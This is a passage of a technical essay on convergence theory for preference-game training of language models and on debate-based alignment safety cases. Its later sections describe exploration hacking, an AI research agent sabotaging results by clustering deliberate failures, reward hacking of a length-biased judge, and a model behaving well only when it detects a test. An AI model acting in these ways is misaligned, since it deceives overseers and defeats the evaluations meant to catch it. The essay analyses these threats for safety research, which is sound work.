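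The coefficient $S$ can also be large. Nan and colleagues bound it by a logarithmic factor times a measure of how well one fixed distribution of pairs could cover every pair of candidate policies. In the three-response game this measure is at most 9, because the uniform distribution gives each of the nine ordered pairs probability $1/9$. With $N$ unrelated responses, the same argument gives a bound of $N^2$, which is too large to be useful for text.

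The table compares the algorithms. It omits the complexity of the model class and gives the dependence on β as it appears in the stated bounds.

| Algorithm | Growth of regret | Factor in β | Computation assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring opponent (Ye and colleagues) | $\sqrt T$ | No exponential | Minimax oracle and search for the most uncertain opponent |
| Greedy sampling | $\log T$ | $e^{1/\beta}$ | Minimax oracle |
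| Greedy sampling, matrix model | $(\log T)^2$ | $1/\beta$, with a possible exponential in $C_{\min}$ | Minimax oracle |
| BENPO | $\log T$ | $1/\beta$ | Minimax oracle and search over all responses |
| ENPO | $\sqrt T$, with about $t^3$ comparisons in round $t$ | $1/\beta^2$ | Exact fit of each policy and search over pairs of policies |

### DENPO on a language model

For their experiments, Nan and colleagues replace ENPO's searches with approximations that need less compute, and call the result DENPO. DENPO produces each new policy by taking a few gradient steps on the regression loss plus the stabilising likelihood term. It replaces the search for an explorer with a second training run that uses a loss similar to DPO's.

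The approximation changes what the explorer does. To simplify the search, the derivation fixes the alternative policy to be the previous one, $\pi_{t-1}$, and adds a KL penalty of strength $b$. The policy that solves the simplified problem is

$$\hat\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{t-1}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{t-1}(y)}\right)^{1/b}.$$

With $b = 1$, the explorer is the current policy. With a smaller $b$, it moves further in the direction of the last update, favouring responses whose probability has just risen. The formula does not depend on which responses the data have covered. In the three-response game, the first round would again contain only copies of B, the likelihood term would favour B, and the explorer would produce B at least as often as before. DENPO would therefore miss A for the same reason as INPO.

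The experiment starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and runs three rounds with 20,000 prompts each. Nan and colleagues train each configuration three times. The table gives average length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Step size η | β | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.0025 | 45.8 | 44.3 |
| 267 | 0.0025 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| 533 | 0.00125 | 39.6 | 47.5 |
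| 1,067 | 0.000625 | 26.8 | 47.9 |

The initial model scores 28.6 and XPO scores 40.8. At the largest step size, INPO scores below the initial model, while DENPO achieves its best result. The difference between INPO and DENPO at this step size is far larger than the variation between runs.

The gap is smaller when each method uses its best setting, with DENPO leading INPO by 2.1 points (standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5, respectively). With three runs each, this is at most suggestive evidence that DENPO is better. The lead is much clearer when GPT-4o mini judges the same benchmark, at 4.6 points (58.3 against 53.7). Nan and colleagues report that DENPO also outperforms the other methods with the same amount of compute.

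These gains are hard to attribute to exploration because several things change at once. The step size grows eightfold and β falls by a factor of four from the first row to the last. Between the columns, DENPO adds both the stabilising term and the explorer. The data also differ, since INPO samples eight responses per prompt and keeps the 70% of pairs with the widest margins, whereas DENPO samples two responses, scores them against four others and trains on every prompt.

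The pattern looks more like the effect of stabilisation than of exploration. At the default step size, where INPO is stable, DENPO does slightly worse, so the explorer has no visible benefit. DENPO overtakes INPO as the step size grows and INPO deteriorates, which is where a term that keeps each policy near its predecessor should help most. Running DENPO at the largest step size without the explorer would distinguish between the two explanations.

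The experiment also uses much larger step sizes than the theorem for ENPO. At β = 0.0025 the theorem uses a step size of 0.005, about 27,000 times smaller than the smallest one in the experiment. The training judgements come from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that scores every response. Preferences derived from scores contain no cycles, so the experiment tests these methods only on games that a conventional reward-based method could also represent.

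## Does a theorem about the limit support a short training run?

The papers that introduced SPPO, INPO, COMAL and EGPO each pair a convergence theorem with a training run on a language model. It is natural to treat the theorem as a reason to trust the trained model, but that inference needs five premises:

1. The algorithm in the theorem converges to the equilibrium.
2. The code follows that algorithm closely.
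3. At the size of the actual run, the remaining distance from the equilibrium is small.
4. If the distance were large, the reported scores would reveal it.
5. The equilibrium is worth reaching.

A good enough test of the trained policy could make up for gaps in the theory, because it would give evidence about the policy no matter how it was trained.

### Whether the ideal algorithm converges

SPPO's theorem covers the average of the policies from all rounds, but the engineer keeps only the last one. Liu and colleagues ran SPPO on the three-response cycle they used to test COMAL, with enough samples to make noise negligible, and its policy circled the equilibrium much as plain self-play does. So in at least some games, the policy that SPPO returns does not converge to the equilibrium.

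INPO's theorem does cover the last policy, though in the regularised game. Zhou and colleagues object that it assumes, without verification, a limit on how far any round's policy drifts from the reference policy. With exact updates, a short argument supplies the limit. Let $S_t$ be the gap between the largest and smallest values of $\log(\pi_t(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over all responses. The regularised update shrinks this gap by a factor of $1-\eta\beta$, and the win rates add at most η:

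$$S_{t+1} \le (1-\eta\beta)\,S_t + \eta.$$

The gap is zero at the reference policy, where training starts, so it never exceeds $1/\beta$ as long as $\eta\beta \le 1$. The premise therefore holds for INPO with exact updates, but a neural network fitted to samples may exceed this bound.

### From the algorithm to the code

The table gives the sizes of the published runs. EGPO updates the model with every batch of 64 prompts, so its run is measured in epochs (passes over the dataset) instead of rounds. The MPO row describes a run by Zhou and colleagues, who used the MPO authors' code.

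| Method | Rounds | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Source of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 3 | About 20,000 per round, new each time | 5, of which 2 kept | PairRM (0.4 billion parameters) |
| INPO | 3 | About 20,000 per round, new each time | 8, of which 2 kept | A preference model with 8 billion parameters, or a reward model |
| COMAL | Up to 42 | About 10,000 per round, each reused up to 7 times | 5, of which 2 kept | A preference model with 8 billion parameters |
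| EGPO | 10 epochs | PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety prompts | 2, plus 1 from the opponent | A preference model with 2 billion parameters |
| MPO | 10 epochs | PKU-SafeRLHF | – | The same model as for EGPO |

These runs use many comparisons. SPPO compares every pair among five responses, which takes 10 comparisons per prompt and about 600,000 in all. INPO's knockout tournament takes 11 per prompt, or about 660,000 in all. 42 rounds of COMAL take about 4.5 million, which is close to the 5.4 million that the pessimistic offline bound required under its most favourable assumptions.

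Rounds are much scarcer. Each prompt has its own equilibrium, and the theorems count the updates made on that prompt. SPPO and INPO use new prompts in every round, so each prompt gets one update. Training can approximate the theorem's sequence of updates only if training on some prompts changes the policy on others in the right way. Liu and colleagues point out that INPO's three rounds amount to a single pass over the instructions in their dataset, and that runs as long as theirs are rare.

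INPO's proof also requires both responses to be random draws from the current policy, but its code doesn't meet this condition. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues train on the winner and loser of a tournament, which generally exaggerates the differences between responses. They then discard the pair if the loser beats the winner in a final match. Ties aside, such a result always completes a cycle, because the winner had beaten the response that eliminated the loser, either directly or through another response. INPO is designed for cyclic preferences, but this step removes some of the clearest examples of them.

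EGPO's code is closer to its theorem because each update is two gradient steps. But the equivalence holds when every response has its own parameter, whereas the experiment trains low-rank adapters. The experiment's optimiser also rescales each gradient, so its learning rate does not correspond to the theorem's η.

Sampling noise can also slow training drastically. In simulations with ten responses and β = 0.01, Zhou and colleagues used a step size of 0.02 with exact win rates and 0.0002 when they estimated the loss from 100 samples per update. At the rate given by their theorem, cutting the divergence from equilibrium by a factor of $e$ takes 5,000 updates with the larger step size and 500,000 with the smaller one.

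The longer runs don't look like the steady convergence in the theorems either. In the COMAL experiments, INPO's average win rate against seven fixed opponents began to fall after 30 rounds. Liu and colleagues suspect that INPO had started to converge or to overfit. MPO's win rate against the initial model stayed between 57% and 59% for six epochs, jumped to 72% in the seventh and fell to 66% by the tenth. Neither pattern proves that training went wrong, because a policy can win less often against fixed opponents while approaching the equilibrium.

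### The distance left after a few rounds

INPO's last-iterate theorem bounds the divergence from the equilibrium by $32/(\beta^2(T+1))$. Zhang and colleagues set β to about 0.0017, so after three rounds the bound is about 2.9 million. Before any training, the reference policy's divergence from the equilibrium is at most $1/(2\beta)$, or about 300. The theorem's bound falls below 300 only after about 38,000 rounds.

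The bound is this weak because the experiment used a step size of 200. The theorem allows steps of that size early on, since its decreasing schedule begins with 600, 400 and 300, but its guarantee comes from the thousands of smaller steps that follow. If the step size stays at 200, the recursion in the proof never brings the bound below 960,000, however long training lasts.

For SPPO's average policy, the no-regret bound derived earlier is $\sqrt{D/(2T)}$, where $D$ is the largest divergence of any opponent from the initial policy and $T$ is the number of rounds. With three rounds, the bound is below one half only if $D$ is less than 1.5. It therefore covers only opponents whose responses are, in geometric average, at most 4.5 times as likely under the opponent as under the initial model. Even for those opponents, reducing the bound to 0.05 would take 300 rounds.

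EGPO's bound is already tens of thousands of updates for 1,000 possible responses and the experiment's β = 0.1. But the experiment samples responses of up to 64 tokens, choosing each token from the ten most likely, which allows up to 10⁶⁴ responses. COMAL's theorem gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't bound the error after 42 rounds.

These are upper bounds, so the trained policies may be much closer to equilibrium than the theorems guarantee, but this would have to be tested.

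### What the reported scores can detect

A win rate against a fixed opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If a policy wins 45% of its matches against some opponent, its exploitability is at least 0.05. A 60% win rate shows only that exploitability is at least zero. In the three-response example, "always A" has an exploitability of 0.2, even though it beats "always B" 70% of the time and ties with both the uniform policy and the policy that plays A 80% of the time.

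A published score sometimes implies a large distance from equilibrium. SPPO's 7-billion-parameter model wins 31% of its matches against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, before the correction for length. GPT-4 Turbo is also a policy, so the model's exploitability under that benchmark's judge is at least about 0.19. A defender of SPPO can fairly reply that a small model cannot represent GPT-4 Turbo's policy, and that the benchmark's judge is GPT-4 Turbo, whereas the PairRM model defined the training game. In that case, the score does not measure the distance that the theorem bounds.

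Precision is a further limit. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts. If each gives one independent verdict and the true win rate is near one half, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{805}} \approx 0.035,$$

or about 3.5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues tested INPO with and without the KL penalty and describe the penalty's benefit as a clear margin. It was 2.2 points with the reward model as rater and 1.0 with the preference model. Running both versions on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise than two independent ones would be, but differences this small could still be noise.

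With several opponents, the union bound divides the 5% failure probability among them. The margin grows to about 4.6 points for six opponents and about 7.1 for a thousand. COMAL's best checkpoint won more than half its matches against each of six opponents, which Liu and colleagues present as a clear advantage. Five of the six win rates remain above 50% after this correction. The sixth, 51.3% against a version of INPO, could easily be a tie or a slight loss.

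Although the margin grows slowly with the number of opponents, even a very large test cannot cover every opponent, because an opponent can choose its answer to each prompt separately. With only two possible answers per prompt, there are already $2^{805}$ possible opponents on the benchmark. Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over all of them gives a margin of 0.59, which is worse than the margin of 0.5 we would get by guessing a win rate of one half without any data. Adding prompts does not help, because each new prompt doubles the number of opponents, which cancels the gain in precision.

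Zhou and colleagues tested their policies on only 100 prompts, with ten responses each. The margin of error on a win rate is about 3 points if all 1,000 matches are independent and nearly 10 if the ten matches on a prompt always turn out alike. EGPO's win rates against MPO, 51% to 53%, differ from 50% by no more than about the smaller margin. They also cite these matches as evidence of non-transitive preferences, since MPO does slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but beats Nash-MD directly. These results don't form a cycle, because both methods beat the reference policy, so a ranking of MPO first, Nash-MD second and the reference policy last fits all three.

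### Training an adversary

A stronger test is to train a second model to beat the trained policy. An engineer freezes the policy $\hat\pi$ and uses $P(y \succ \hat\pi)$ as the second model's reward for each response $y$. Because $\hat\pi$ no longer changes, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward. The engineer then measures the second model's win rate on new prompts. If it wins 60% of the time, the exploitability of $\hat\pi$ is at least 0.10, minus the margin of error. The margin doesn't need a union bound because the engineer tests only one opponent on these prompts. To test a policy in the regularised game, the engineer also has to include both KL penalties.

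A version that uses less compute skips training the adversary. The adversary draws 16 responses from $\hat\pi$ and submits the one with the highest estimated win rate against $\hat\pi$. Against the policy of 80% A, 10% B and 10% C, it finds C in 81% of its attempts and wins about 61% of the time. This gives a lower bound of 0.11 on the exploitability, whose true value is 0.14.

None of the language-model experiments for SPPO, INPO, COMAL or EGPO includes a trained adversary. Zhou and colleagues compute the duality gap against the best opponent, but only in simulated games with 10 or 100 responses. The closest test in the other papers is a reranking experiment by Wu and colleagues, who sampled 16 responses from SPPO's final model and used PairRM to select the best. This raised the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 28.5% to 32.1%. They take this as a sign that SPPO had not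 over-optimised PairRM. It also suggests that SPPO had not reached PairRM's equilibrium, where every response the policy gives would win exactly half the time against the policy, so PairRM would have little basis for choosing among them.

If the adversary fails, the conclusion is much weaker. An adversary that learns from its own samples can miss a rare winning response for the same reason that INPO can, especially if it starts from the same model. Starting several adversaries from different models, or giving them answers written by a stronger model, would make a failure more informative, but the failure would still not give an upper bound.

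### The equilibrium as a target

If training did reach the equilibrium of the original game, the policy would be Smith-consistent, meaning that it would give only responses from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside the group. If an equilibrium policy gave some response outside this set, an opponent could copy the policy but answer only from the set. The opponent would win half the time when the policy also answered from the set and more than half the time otherwise, but no opponent can win more than half the time overall against an equilibrium policy. (If the policy never answered from the set, any member would beat it.) The equilibrium does not satisfy preference matching, which requires a policy to give responses in proportion to their support among raters. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the equilibrium is "always A", and the other 40% never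 get the answer they prefer. With a KL penalty and a uniform reference policy, the policy sometimes answers B, because the odds of A over B become $\exp((p-\tfrac12)/\beta)$ when a share $p$ prefers A. But matching a 60–40 split requires β ≈ 0.25 and matching a 90–10 split requires β ≈ 0.18, so no single penalty matches every split. The penalty also gives every response some probability, so the policy is no longer Smith-consistent.

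The equilibrium can also be a bad target if the rater that defines it is biased. With PairRM as the judge, the final model from iterative IPO, a rival method, beat SPPO's final model. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's bias towards long responses, which IPO exploited. They may well be right, since IPO's responses averaged 2,760 characters to SPPO's 2,163, and IPO did much worse on the benchmarks that GPT-4 judged. But in the game that PairRM defines, exploiting the bias is good play, and an equilibrium policy would not lose to a policy that exploits it. The result is evidence that SPPO had not reached the equilibrium, and that its model was better as a result. Wu and colleagues credit SPPO's "more robust regularization", but the game in their theorem has no penalty for drifting from the initial model.

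### The case for asymptotic theorems

Defenders of asymptotic analysis have three good arguments. The first is that every run in the table uses a model as the rater, and anyone can query a model as often as they like. Zhou and colleagues call their preference model the ground truth, noting that human annotators could replace it. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one response's win rate against a policy to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes at most about 18,000 queries, which requires little compute for a model of PairRM's size. Human judgements are needed only to train the preference model, which is an ordinary supervised-learning problem with its own held-out tests. On this view, finite-sample theory applies to training the preference model, and a theorem that assumes known preferences accurately describes the policy training that follows.

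The worst-case constants are also loose, as the tabular example showed. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the ordinary regularised update performed about as well as EGPO at the larger values of β, although the rate they give for it is slower and applies to the average policy. A bound of 2.9 million after three rounds may therefore reflect the proof technique more than the algorithm.

The best-supported argument is that limit theorems help engineers choose methods. Theory predicts that iterative IPO, which approximates plain self-play, will be unstable. In the COMAL experiments, it improved faster than the other methods at first, then fell behind after six rounds while its responses grew rapidly longer. An engineer who compared the methods after three rounds would probably have picked it. Theory also suggested moving the reference policy when progress stalled. Liu and colleagues did this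 after 12 rounds, and COMAL kept improving until about round 36, whereas INPO with the original reference policy made little progress between rounds 12 and 24. The experiments used only one model and one preference model, and the growing length may have a separate cause, but the results matched the theory about which methods would hold up over more rounds.

### What exact preferences hide

Critics can answer that the same idealisation hid INPO's exploration failure, which arises only when sampled pairs replace exact win rates. Unlimited queries to the preference model do not fix this failure, because the algorithm queries the model only about responses it has sampled.

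More queries locate the preference model's equilibrium more precisely, but they don't correct the model's errors. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, PairRM judged each round of the IPO baseline to be better than the one before. Over the same three rounds, the baseline's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 23.8% to 21.1% and then 20.1%, while its average response grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters. More accurate optimisation would presumably have made this worse. Held-out tests of the preference model offer limited protection, because they measure its accuracy on the kind of responses it was trained on, and optimisation shifts the policy towards other kinds.

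This seems to me the decisive weakness in the defence. Splitting the process into two stages is justified only if someone bounds the preference model's error on the responses that self-play will produce, which is the coverage problem from the offline setting. Limit theorems are still useful for rejecting methods that would fail even under ideal conditions, but they are poor evidence that a particular trained model is hard to beat.

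Finite-sample theorems would be better evidence if their assumptions held, but they too are idealised. Realisability is hard to test. When a preference model disagrees with 30% of human votes, the cause could be an inadequate model class or disagreement among the raters, and telling these apart requires several votes on the same pair. The assumption of a finite class of candidates is easy to satisfy in principle, since a network with 16-bit parameters has finitely many settings, but counting them led to a requirement of 10¹⁵ comparisons. Finite-sample theorems do include quantities that someone would have to measure, such as coverage, which theorems about exact preferences leave out.

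A finite-sample guarantee that assumes a minimax oracle shows that the fitted game is close to the true one, but leaves open how to solve the fitted game. Self-play is the usual candidate for solving it, and the limit theorems describe how many rounds it needs. An engineer who replaces the oracle with three rounds of self-play has to add the remaining optimisation error to the guarantee, and the available bounds on that error are too large to be useful at the values of β in these experiments.

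## Debate training and safety arguments that rest on asymptotic guarantees

Debate is another form of self-play, and some researchers hope to base safety arguments on its equilibrium. Two copies of a model argue about a question in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker model, and training rewards the copy that convinces the judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 for questions too hard for the judge to answer alone. They hoped that honest answers would win at equilibrium, because a false answer has a flaw somewhere and the opponent gains by pointing it out.

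Examining a hard question completely would mean considering every argument and every possible reply. The debaters follow a single line of argument, each steering towards the opponent's weakest point, and the judge checks only where it ends. Similarly, one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, even though it follows only one of very many possible paths.

In the preference game, both players have the same task, so the value of the game is one half. In many debate protocols, one player, usually called Alice, proposes and defends an answer, and the other, Bob, looks for faults in it. Nobody knows the value of such a game in advance, so we can't tell from a steady 50% win rate how far the players are from equilibrium. That distance is the sum of what Alice and Bob could each gain by switching to a best response.

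### What the guarantee covers

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses "asymptotic guarantee" to mean a proof that a process with enough resources will produce a system that meets some specification. The resources include training time, the quality of human data and the capacity of the neural network. These roughly match the three idealisations behind the convergence theorems for preference games. The team wants to use such proofs as one part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The other parts would include tests of the model's behaviour, studies of its internals and evidence that training has in fact converged. The team says it is far from being able to make such a case.

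Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline what one might look like. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
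3. In deployment, the error rate does not drift above a slightly larger limit ε.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Buhl and colleagues define an asymptotic guarantee as an argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment, so whether training converges is a separate claim. This makes debate theory less complete than the theory of preference games. The theorems for Nash-MD and EGPO prove that an idealised algorithm reaches the equilibrium, whereas most theorems about debate only describe how debaters behave at equilibrium. Chen and co-authors (2024) and Buzaglo and co-authors (2025) do analyse how debaters might reach it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that both papers treat debate as a repeated game with fixed payoffs. They prove that play converges on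 average, given a subroutine that optimises over the huge space of possible arguments.

The word "approximate" in the first claim needs a number. Suppose that neither debater can raise its average win rate by more than γ. Suppose also that whenever Alice answers wrongly, she could have given the correct answer and won at least Δ more often against the same Bob. If she is wrong on a fraction ε′ of questions, correcting only those answers would gain her at least ε′Δ. Therefore

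$$\varepsilon' \le \frac{\gamma}{\Delta}.$$

With Δ = 0.2, a γ of 0.01 still allows 5% of answers to be wrong, and an error rate of 0.1% requires γ = 0.0002. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring one win rate to within 0.0002 takes about 46 million judged debates, though running both policies on the same questions would require considerably fewer. γ also has to cover every strategy a debater could have used, including those it never tried.

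### Has training converged?

Buhl and colleagues accept diminishing returns from further training as evidence of a local equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing slightly. They have much less evidence that a local equilibrium is also a global one. They cite a proof that equilibria of small tabular games can be computed efficiently, but call this weak evidence because debate between language models is not a tabular game.

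The main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a high-reward strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. For instance, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. INPO can miss a better response by chance if it never samples one, whereas a model that is exploration hacking would withhold it on purpose. In both cases the reward levels off, so training looks finished.

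The safety case therefore requires an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that no untried strategy would earn much more. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to obtain one. They suggest, among other things, freezing Alice, continuing to train Bob and checking whether Alice's reward falls. This is the trained-adversary test from the previous section, but here Bob may be withholding the same arguments as Alice if Bob started as a copy of Alice.

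Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested convergence in a real debate training run at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They then matched each of the two players, Alice and Bob, against versions of its opponent from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice improved consistently only for about the first 40% of training steps and Bob for about the first 25%, and the players showed no clear cycling.

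This is better evidence than a flat win rate, because a win rate can stay flat while both players keep changing in step with each other. But all the opponents came from the same run, so the test could not reveal a strategy that neither player had tried. Alice also still made many errors, even though play had settled. Her peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training without a critic and 77.3% for training on the known correct answers. Most of her errors probably reflect the limits of the model, but they still count in the safety case because Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers.

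Like PairRM, the judge in this experiment was biased towards long text. In early runs without a word limit on critiques, Bob learned to exploit this bias and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome without such limits. Even with the limits, Bob rarely conceded late in training, although his instructions were to confirm correct solutions.

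### When the honest strategy costs too much

An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can find with the computing power available. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but be unable to point to the faulty step. If such arguments succeed, honesty is no longer the best strategy a real model can learn, even if it would be the best strategy for a debater with unlimited computing power.

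The safety case relies on prover-estimator debate to avoid this. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob assigns each a probability. The protocol works for questions where small errors in these probabilities do not change the final answer, a condition called stability. However, the proof that a suitable Bob exists depends on an exponential-time algorithm, a limitation that UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists among its open problems. The institute suspects that this is unavoidable without further assumptions. A suitable Bob may therefore exist but require too much computation to find.

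*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In its example, Alice claims that most of the published papers on a topic support some assumption. If there are 99 papers and she claims that 66 support it, but most do not, then at least 17 of her 66 are false examples, and Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding one by picking at random. If she had claimed only 50, a single false example could overturn the majority, and Bob might have only a one-in-fifty chance of picking it. The protocol lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile.

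The number ρ measures fragility. If Alice is lying, Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ, which is one in four for the 66 papers. The debate then continues on the subclaim he picked, so his chance of still following the lie after $d$ levels is at least $\rho^{-d}$. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1 in 1,024, and about 3,100 repetitions are enough to catch a lie with 95% probability. Ten levels take about 3.1 million repetitions. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and seeing the answers.

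These numbers matter for training as well as for checking answers. An honest Alice always wins, but in the worst case with five levels, a lying Alice wins 1,023 of every 1,024 single debates, so the advantage of honesty, Δ, is about 0.001. By the inequality above, keeping wrong answers below 0.1% would require training the players to within about a millionth of equilibrium. Running thousands of debates on each question raises Δ to nearly one but takes correspondingly more resources.

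The new protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy on each individual question, meaning that honesty is best whatever the opponent does. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over questions, and only ensures that for each dishonest Alice there is some Bob who can beat her, possibly a different Bob for each Alice. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be much easier to train, but they prove no theorem about training. Against a weak Bob who never finds a false subclaim, lying does just as well as honesty, so early training might give Alice no reason to be honest.

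### Learning from the judge's verdicts

Lechner and colleagues do study training. In each round the debaters receive a new yes-or-no question, propose an answer, exchange arguments and see the judge's verdict. They know that the judge comes from a particular set, but not which judge it is, and they never see the correct answers.

If the debaters cooperate and the judge makes no errors, the best deterministic method makes at most $d$ mistakes, however long training lasts, where $d$ depends on the set of possible judges. If $d$ is 100, at most 0.1% of the answers over 100,000 rounds are wrong. This guarantee applies to finite training, but it does not limit when the mistakes happen, and all 100 could come after a million correct answers. The method that achieves it also searches through every way the training could continue, so nobody can run it on a language model.

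Competing debaters can do much worse. In one of their examples, the same question comes up in every round, and Alice chooses an answer and one of two arguments. The first argument makes the judge announce the true answer whatever Bob replies. The second makes the judge announce whatever answer Bob gives. With probability 1/4, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. If Bob always concedes, she keeps winning and never changes her choice, so the expected number of mistakes in $T$ rounds is at least $T/4$. If Bob always contradicts her, the expected number is at most 1.5.

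Conceding is optimal for Bob in the analysis only because every Bob loses every round against the strongest possible Alice. Ordinary training would reward Bob for contradicting her, so the example does not predict what usually happens, but it shows why an exploration guarantee is necessary. Both players would appear to have converged while Alice gave the wrong answer in every round.

Buhl and colleagues also expect random judge errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones, but Lechner and colleagues prove that for some sets of judges, $k$ wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to $kd$. If the judge errs in a fixed share of rounds, the debaters' error rate can therefore stay far above that share. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the labels themselves, the error rate approaches the share of wrong labels.

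Another of their examples shows how random errors can fail to wash out. On each question, one of the four possible pairs of arguments misleads the judge. Now suppose that the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of rounds, whatever the arguments. The verdict is then wrong with probability

$$\tfrac13+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac12,$$

so it contains no information and the debaters can only guess. If the extra errors affected only 10% of rounds, the verdict would be right 67.5% of the time, and the debaters could find the answer by taking a majority over many rounds. The expectation of Buhl and colleagues is therefore reasonable when verdicts are usually right, but a safety case would have to show how often they are.

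### Keeping the error rate low in deployment

The third claim in the safety case relies on continued training. Debate evaluates everything the agent does, and the developer retrains the model every $k$ decisions. Let $h$ be the most harm that one decision can do. Buhl and colleagues give a bound on the total loss over $T$ decisions, compared with a perfectly aligned system, of order

$$h\,k\sqrt{T} + h\,\varepsilon' T.$$

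The first term comes from the delay before each retraining, and the second from errors that remain at equilibrium. With ε′ = 0.001, retraining every 100 decisions, and a million decisions in total, the first term is $100{,}000h$ and the second is $1{,}000h$, ignoring constants. The second term exceeds the first only after about ten billion decisions. For a shorter deployment, the speed of retraining matters more than the error rate that debate theory is meant to bound.

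Bounds of this kind come from online learning theory, which usually assumes a convex loss, meaning one with no local minimum worse than the global minimum where training could get stuck. The talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* mentions proofs of efficient convergence for convex losses, but a language model's loss is not convex.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies a safeguard at deployment without changing how the model is trained. It adapts conformal methods, which typically use past cases to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate on new cases below a target. These methods give finite-sample guarantees, but their standard form requires new cases to resemble the past ones.

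### Average errors and chosen errors

With ε = 0.001 and a million actions, about 1,000 fail. Standard learning theory treats these failures as random. UK AISI points out that the worst case for safety is a capable model that chooses where to fail.

Suppose the million actions consist of 1,000 research runs of 1,000 actions each, and that sabotaging a run takes five bad actions. If failures are random and independent, about four of the 1,000 runs contain five or more. A model that chooses when to fail could sabotage 200 runs at the same average error rate by putting its failures in groups of five.

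Buhl and colleagues account for part of this in their safety case. They assume that every error does the worst harm possible, then argue that the setting can tolerate the expected number of errors. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and the developer resets the datacentre after each run so that bad actions cannot build up. But an expected one error per run could mean five errors in a fifth of the runs and none in the rest, so the argument also needs a limit on how much errors can cluster.

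The developer also runs several debates on each finished research paper and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing one debate and the results are independent, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five. Repetition does not help if the paper passes because of a blind spot the judge has in every debate.

A bound on the average error can be enough in low-stakes settings, where a few errors do little damage, but not in high-stakes settings, where one failure could be catastrophic. If each action has an independent 0.001 chance of failure, the chance of getting through 1,000 actions without one is only about 37%. Buhl and colleagues accept that their third and fourth claims fail in high-stakes settings. They suggest using debate to check many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, but say this would only partly solve the problem.

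Testing can bound a model's failure rate without relying on the theory. If a model fails with probability $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. Setting this bound to 5% gives $p = \ln(20)/n$, so a model that passes all $n$ trials has a failure rate below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. About 3,000 trials without a failure support a limit of 0.1%, which may be good enough in a low-stakes setting. A 95% chance of completing a million actions without a failure requires a failure rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁸, and showing that by testing takes about 58 million trials without a failure.

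The 3/n rule does not assume convergence, but it requires deployment to resemble the tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass any number of trials. Testers must also be able to recognise failures, which is hard for people to do on the questions debate is meant for. The safety case also relies on continued training, and each update produces a model that has not been through the earlier trials.

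Buhl and colleagues suggest combining several independent arguments that may each be imperfect. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1% if they are independent, but up to 10% if they share a weakness. Current safety techniques are unlikely to provide many nines of reliability and might all fail at once for the same reasons, according to the host's summary of the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*.

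### What the Alignment Project asks for

UK AISI started the Alignment Project, an international research fund, in July 2025, and its agenda includes several of these gaps. The questions in UK AISI's *Learning Theory* include whether theory offers a way to detect when training is stuck at a local minimum, how to maintain an error rate of ε in deployment, and whether a method can still guarantee low regret in an environment with irreversible "traps". Another is whether some critical learning rate guarantees that debate training converges to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy. Kenton and colleagues had to settle a similar question by experiment, and cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable.

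Another goal of the agenda is to prove that mirror-descent learners, the family that includes Nash-MD, approach an equilibrium when their opponents are reshuffled every round, and to bound their worst-case loss in payoff. Such a result would be close to the finite-time guarantees for preference games, but with a changing population of opponents.

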